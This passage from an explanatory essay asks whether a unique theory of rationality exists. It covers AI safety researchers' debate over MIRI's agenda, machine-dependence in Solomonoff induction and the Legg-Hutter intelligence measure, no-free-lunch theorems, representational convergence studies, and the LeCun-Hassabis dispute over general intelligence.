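Ngo later said that his doubt was mainly about the limit of ever greater intelligence. He thought fitness was a sound concept but "perfect fitness" wasn't, because nobody can say what an organism with unlimited fitness would be like, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality. His suspicion is correct for computable predictors. There is no best one, because any computable predictor can be improved by averaging it, half and half, with the program for its diagonal sequence. The new predictor loses at most one extra bit in total on any sequence, and its advantage on the diagonal sequence grows without limit.

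### Does the research depend on the answer?

The dispute began over priorities in AI safety. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were working on mathematical theories of ideal and limited agents, and Ngo linked his doubts about that work to his doubts about realism.

Demski, who worked at MIRI, thought that Ngo had picked the wrong question. He considered rationality closer to fitness than to momentum, but didn't see why this should matter much, since biologists find fitness indispensable without worrying about how real it is. He compared MIRI to someone urging biologists to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics to people who reply that biologists don't need one. He also denied that the research was about a perfect limit. Logical induction, for instance, describes how a reasoner with limited computation can improve.

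In an earlier comment on the essay, Demski said he didn't believe in a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence "out there in the world". He said he worked on these subjects because he was still confused about them, and because he thought it fairly hopeless to try to make AI safe while people were so confused.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked more specifically whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. A programmer can write `x + y` without thinking about how the machine adds, and search engines are built on many layers of such reliable parts. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions that follow from it fairly directly. People can infer from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but they can't build ten more layers of engineering on that inference. Shah expected theories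 of rationality to remain imprecise, and real AI systems to be several layers away from them.

Demski agreed that this was where they differed. He compared the aim to computer security, where a good argument rests on a few very likely assumptions and needs no exact model of the attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be true of the system people actually build. *Something like realism about rationality* distinguishes Shah's doubt that a precise theory would help from Ngo's doubt that there was one to find.

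Ngo says his position has since changed "dramatically" and is now very close to what he used to call realism. He thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

The question is hard to answer partly because "a theory of rationality" could mean several things, and an argument that defeats one of them may not apply to the others.

| Possible target | What it would be | What would count against it |
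|---|---|---|
| A unique best learner | One learner that no other can beat | Rival learners that each win on some data, with no neutral way to choose |
| A common standard | One scale for ranking all learners | Equally acceptable versions of the scale that give opposite rankings |
| A family of good learners | Features that successful learners share | Successful learners with little in common |
| A theory of trade-offs | Laws about what a learner can achieve with given time, memory and data | Nothing to say beyond individual cases |

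The averaging argument rules out a unique best computable learner. It doesn't rule out a theory of trade-offs, and Legg's theorem is a small part of such a theory. Solomonoff's learner isn't computable, so it needs a separate test.

### Emeralds that turn blue tomorrow

Solomonoff induction is really a collection of learners, one for each universal machine. The *invariance theorem* limits how far they can differ. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that for every string $x$

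$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)| \le c$$

The constant $c$ is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. If $c$ is 1,000 bits, the two machines differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol on a string of a million bits, but the theorem gives no useful limit for a string of 50 bits.

Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two universal machines and then consider longer and longer data, the difference in complexity per symbol between them shrinks toward zero. But if we fix the data first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. For example, given a million coin flips, we can design a machine that prints them when its input starts with 1. When its input starts with 0, it runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine. This machine is also universal, and the million flips have a complexity of one bit on it. The invariance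 theorem still holds, but the constant that bounds the difference between the two machines is about a million bits.

A real learner is always in the second situation, because it has a certain amount of data and has to predict what comes next. In the discussion of Lang's defence, one critic gave an example and credited it to Jesse Clifton. Every emerald so far has been green. In an ordinary language, "emeralds stay green" is shorter than "emeralds are green until tonight and blue from tomorrow". But one can design a language in which the second is shorter. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman had used such a case in the 1950s, with the invented word "grue".)

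Suppose the difference is 20 bits each way. A learner using the ordinary language then gives odds of about a million to one that tomorrow's emerald will be green, and a learner using the odd language gives the same odds that it will be blue. No evidence collected before tomorrow can settle the disagreement, since both hypotheses fit all of it equally well.

When tomorrow's emerald turns out green, the second learner loses about 20 bits and drops its mistaken hypothesis. The invariance theorem limits how many times this can happen, but not when. A constant of 1,000 bits allows fifty losses of that size, and the next could come a century from now.

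It is hard to turn the obvious reply, that the second language is silly, into a rule. In 2010 Markus Müller studied universal computers that imitate one another at random, hoping that the unnatural machines would be those that others seldom imitate. He proved that the process has no stable set of probabilities, so it cannot rank the machines. The critic who credited Clifton suggested starting from what the theories claim about the world rather than from their wording. That may well be right, but it means giving up on measuring simplicity by program length alone.

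So the ideal doesn't provide a unique best learner for finite data. It comes close in the long run, because on any sequence the total losses of two Solomonoff learners stay within a constant of each other. Neth argued that their computable approximations may not have even that guarantee. Complexity theorists deal with a similar problem by making coarser claims. Whether a task takes $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps can depend on the kind of computer, but whether it takes polynomial time is the same for all ordinary computers. Kosoy thinks the most general part of a theory of intelligence would consist of similarly coarse claims, with messier parts added for particular hardware and environments.

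### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter proposed a common standard in 2007. They defined intelligence, roughly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is a program that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. If $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's intelligence is

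$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu$$

Simpler environments get more weight, and which environments count as simple again depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter examined this dependence in a 2015 paper on bad universal priors, and their results were entirely negative.

Suppose an agent can go left or right at each step. One environment gives a total reward of 0.5, spread out over time, to an agent that always goes left, and gives nothing more after the first step to the right. We can design a universal machine that describes this environment in one bit and adds seven bits to the description of every other environment. A device that always goes left then scores at least 0.25. All the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/128, so an agent that starts by going right scores less than 0.01, however well it does in them. The device that always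 goes left is within 0.01 of the highest possible score.

Leike and Hutter proved that this works in general. For any computable way of behaving, some universal machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. An AIXI agent, which is optimal by the standard of its own machine, can score close to the minimum by the standard of another. They also considered a weaker notion that needs no weights, *Pareto optimality*. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every agent meets this condition, because for every agent some environment rewards exactly what that agent does.

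A bad choice of machine harms an agent more than a predictor. Suppose AIXI uses the machine from the example in a world where going left gives the promised rewards and going right would give twice as much. The agent always goes left because it expects to lose everything if it goes right. Its rewards are consistent with this belief, and only going right would refute it. The learner that expected blue emeralds sees the next emerald whatever it predicts, so it can correct its mistake. No known invariance theorem limits AIXI's losses from a bad choice of machine.

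So Legg and Hutter's formula isn't a single standard until someone picks the machine. People could agree on a small, ordinary one. Legg and Joel Veness did roughly this in 2011, using random programs in a minimal programming language as the environments, and the more sophisticated learning agents generally scored higher. I.Q. tests and benchmarks also depend on somebody's choices, and people find them useful. But such a standard is a convention, so a bad score alone doesn't show that an agent is irrational.

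### No free lunch

People often cite the *no free lunch* theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, as proof that general learning is impossible. For example, a learner in Mingard and colleagues' experiments on seven-bit functions sees the right answers for 64 of the 128 inputs. If all the ways to fill in the other answers are equally likely, each unseen answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the learner has seen. Every learner therefore gets half of them right on average, including one that always picks the more complicated hypothesis.

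The theorem relies on the very strong assumption that all functions are equally likely. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, so a world drawn this way would almost certainly have no patterns. No learner could learn anything there, so failing to do so is not a flaw. Solomonoff's prior gives patterned functions much more weight, so the averages are no longer equal for a learner that uses it.

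The no-free-lunch theorems still show that a learner needs some bias to learn anything. Sterkenburg treats this as the machine-learning counterpart of the Bayesian view that no prior is right for all circumstances. He adds that the precise results depend on how one defines the problem and success, and that with weak enough definitions there are free lunches. The theorems therefore count against any learner being best in every conceivable world. They don't show that each practical problem needs its own specially designed learner, though people often draw that lesson from them.

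Micah Goldblum and colleagues disputed that lesson in 2024. They argued that real datasets are far simpler than random ones and that neural networks have a matching bias toward simplicity. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and language models gave higher probability to simple sequences than to complex ones, even before training. They also described how a single learner can adjust to both small and large datasets, for which engineers would usually pick models of different sizes by hand.

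These results are good evidence that one bias can serve many purposes, but not that it is the best bias or that it is Solomonoff's. "Simple" here means simple in the languages and file formats that people use, and the datasets are ones people thought worth collecting. Someone with the blue-emerald language would call the same datasets complicated. The agreement between networks and the world is still real, and it supports the idea of a family of good learners.

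### Do different networks end up alike?

If good learners belong to a family, networks that differ in design and training should become more alike as they improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is happening, a claim they called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. To measure how alike two networks were, they took each picture in a set, found its nearest neighbours in one network's representations, and counted how many were also its nearest neighbours in the other's.

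Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks represented pictures more similarly. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more like those of vision networks when given captions of the same pictures. Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations are good enough as the number of tasks grows, and that a bias towards simplicity narrows the choice further. But the highest agreement between language and vision was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they said they didn't know whether to call this strong. The score compares each picture's ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand pictures, so chance alone would give about 0.01. The language and vision representations clearly have something in common, but they also differ a great deal.

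Some later evidence is more favourable. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between the lists of numbers that different language models use to represent text, without any examples of the same text in both forms. This would hardly be possible unless the models' representations had a similar overall shape.

Critics have mostly questioned the measurements. Laure Ciernik and colleagues reported in 2025 that two networks may look similar on one set of pictures and less similar on another, and that the extent of this variation depends on their training objectives. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise their similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, much of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared, but agreement about which items are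 close neighbours remained, even between vision and language. They proposed the more modest hypothesis that networks converge on these local relationships.

The modest version seems about right on the present evidence, though little about rationality follows from it. The networks in these studies have similar designs and learned by gradient descent from overlapping collections of data, which may explain their agreement. Even on sums modulo 59, where each question has only one right answer, many networks didn't arrange the numbers in circles as the others did. Two learners can also sort pictures in the same way but differ completely in how they update on new evidence. A family of good learners would need common features in their updating too, which the comparisons of representations didn't test.

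### LeCun and Hassabis on "general"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in an interview that it does not, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, by the no free lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. By "general" he meant able in principle to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that brains and large AI models come close to this.

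LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about words. He didn't deny that a trained person with endless pens and paper could carry out any computation, but he argued that a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. To support this, he pointed out that the optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each one carries a 0 or a 1, a yes-or-no question about what we see is a function of a million bits, and specifying an arbitrary function of that kind takes $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The brain has about $10^{14}$ connections, which at 32 bits each hold some $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so it can compute only a vanishingly small share of the possible functions.

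The count is correct, but it applies to every physical device. Nothing could be general in the sense of handling all functions, nearly all of which are patternless anyway, so the count doesn't show that people are more specialised than some other possible mind. LeCun's point about efficiency is better, because it is about how much different systems can do with the resources they have.

Hassabis's definition has the opposite weakness. Very simple machines can run any program, given unlimited time and memory, but they learn nothing. Putnam showed that no program can learn everything computable. People can, however, follow almost any procedure once they know it, and invent some new ones.

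On these definitions, both of them can be right about the same person. Someone who knows linear algebra could find the hidden subset in the 50-bit parity problem from 60 examples by hand in a few days, but might look at the examples for years without developing an intuition for the right label. To compare such a person with a network, or with another person, we have to specify how much time, memory and data each may use, and on which problems. A theory of trade-offs would deal with these quantities, but only fragments of one exist for learners as capable as people or large networks.
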